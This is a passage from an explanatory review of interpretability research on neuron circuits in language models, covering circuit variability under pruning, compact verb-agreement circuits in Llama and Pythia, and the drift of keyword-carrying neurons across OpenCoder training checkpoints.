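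Chen and colleagues reply that removing any one of the three core connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they split the task by the order of the names, they also found small circuits for each half that avoided all three connections. The core is therefore important for the task as a whole, but the model can handle either half without it.

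The objective of the search also affects how much circuits vary. With another pruning method, the minimum similarity between circuits was 6% when they had to get the right name and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the docstring task, the same change raised the minimum from 11% to 34%. Some of the variation therefore arises because the first objective requires a circuit to reproduce very little of what the model does.

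### The case for compact neuron circuits

Other results suggest that some behaviours really do depend on few neurons. Arora and colleagues ranked hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They then kept the top $k$, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured *faithfulness*:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

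Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate averaged. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on sentences that weren't used for the ranking. Averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference.

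This evidence is harder to dismiss than evidence from a pruned circuit, because the ranking comes from the intact model and the researcher chooses only how many neurons to keep.

In a second test, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, they found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and grouped these by ideas such as Texas and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions tested, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

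*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller circuit for verb agreement in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to the opposite answer. The figures were similar (73% and 82%) on natural sentences from Wikipedia, which the researchers had not used to build the circuit.

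These results are strong, but they cover narrow choices. Comparing "is" with "are" cancels out whatever the model needs to predict either verb. A mechanism with few neurons is also not necessarily simple. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among their top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

Wilam's rule always selects 7,373 carriers in OpenCoder, based on how strongly neurons respond, so that count doesn't show that a keyword construct needs thousands of neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect on the model's prediction of the colon after `for x in items` might produce a much shorter list.

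### Neurons that keep changing

The list also depends on which training checkpoint a researcher examines. Neuroscientists call it *representational drift* when the neurons that carry some information change while an animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam looked for the equivalent in 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens.

At positions where Python's grammar restricts the next token, the model had mostly stopped improving by 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through training. After that, the loss was flat in 20 of the 24 series that Wilam followed, but the carriers kept changing. The table gives the share of a construct's carriers replaced between two checkpoints, after subtracting the 16% that differs when Wilam redraws the prompts.

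| Distance between checkpoints | Period | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4–84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

The change slows during training but doesn't stop. Wilam predicted before the analysis that most constructs would settle, but none of the 169 did. To check that the test could detect settling, Wilam added artificial examples of it to the data. The test detected over 99% of the examples that settled abruptly and of those that settled gradually by 500 billion tokens, but none that settled gradually at 1 trillion or later.

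The 5% cut-off doesn't explain the result. Wilam repeated the analysis with six cut-offs, which selected between 744 and 14,424 neurons, and no construct's set of neurons settled under any of them. Some of the turnover is small, since a third of the neurons that leave a set are still in the top 10%. But the full profile, which needs no cut-off, also keeps changing.

Analysis choices nearly changed the answer here too. Under the original rule, twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same checkpoint near the end of training. Wilam traced this to the last checkpoints being closer to the ones they were compared with, so less had changed between them.

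Neurons that left a set later returned in 57% of about 18 million cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The complete earlier set never reappeared. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct.

Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training noise moves the model among them. Noise alone should have produced a steady rate of change and slower change for common constructs, but Wilam found neither. These results come from one training run at a constant learning rate, however. On a short branch where the learning rate fell, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly, though the training data changed at the same time.

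Yao and colleagues found that their agreement circuits were more stable. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training. The main attention head later changed, but 18 of the 21 most important neurons at step 18,000 were still among the most important at step 143,000. Across ten training runs of a smaller model, the important neurons also largely persisted, while the leading heads often changed.

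The two findings are compatible, because Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen neurons by their effect on the output, whereas Wilam selected thousands by their response. Wilam's changing set could contain a small, stable group. If so, a strong response doesn't identify that group, since even the top 1% of Wilam's neurons kept changing. Ranking OpenCoder's neurons by their effect on the output at each checkpoint would directly test whether such a group exists.

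### Several valid circuits or an invented one

Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score for a colon, and the model predicts a colon when the score is at least 3. Any three of these neurons are enough, so there are ten valid three-neuron circuits, each describing part of what the model does. Putting the other two neurons back makes the colon more likely.

An invented circuit, by contrast, can break when the missing components are put back. It can also fail on inputs that the search didn't use. Many of Drori's pruned circuits failed in this way, but the circuits that Makou and colleagues found for one band of words also worked on the other bands.

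The two circuits in GPT-2 that share only 96 connections are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues argue that both are active in the normal model. But when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Their search also favours circuits whose removal ruins performance, which partly explains the drop. Restoring random parts of the rest of the model would help to tell the two explanations apart, as would running the same search on a rule that GPT-2 doesn't follow.

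A list of keyword neurons that changes with the prompts or the checkpoint is therefore not necessarily an artefact, because the model may have many neurons that can serve the same function. But a single search doesn't justify calling the neurons it finds *the* `import` neurons. It would be more informative to report how often each neuron recurs across budgets, prompt sets and checkpoints, and to test whether different versions of the list have the same effect on new code. Recurrence alone doesn't show that a neuron is relevant, because a flaw in the prompts can make the search select the same irrelevant neurons every time.
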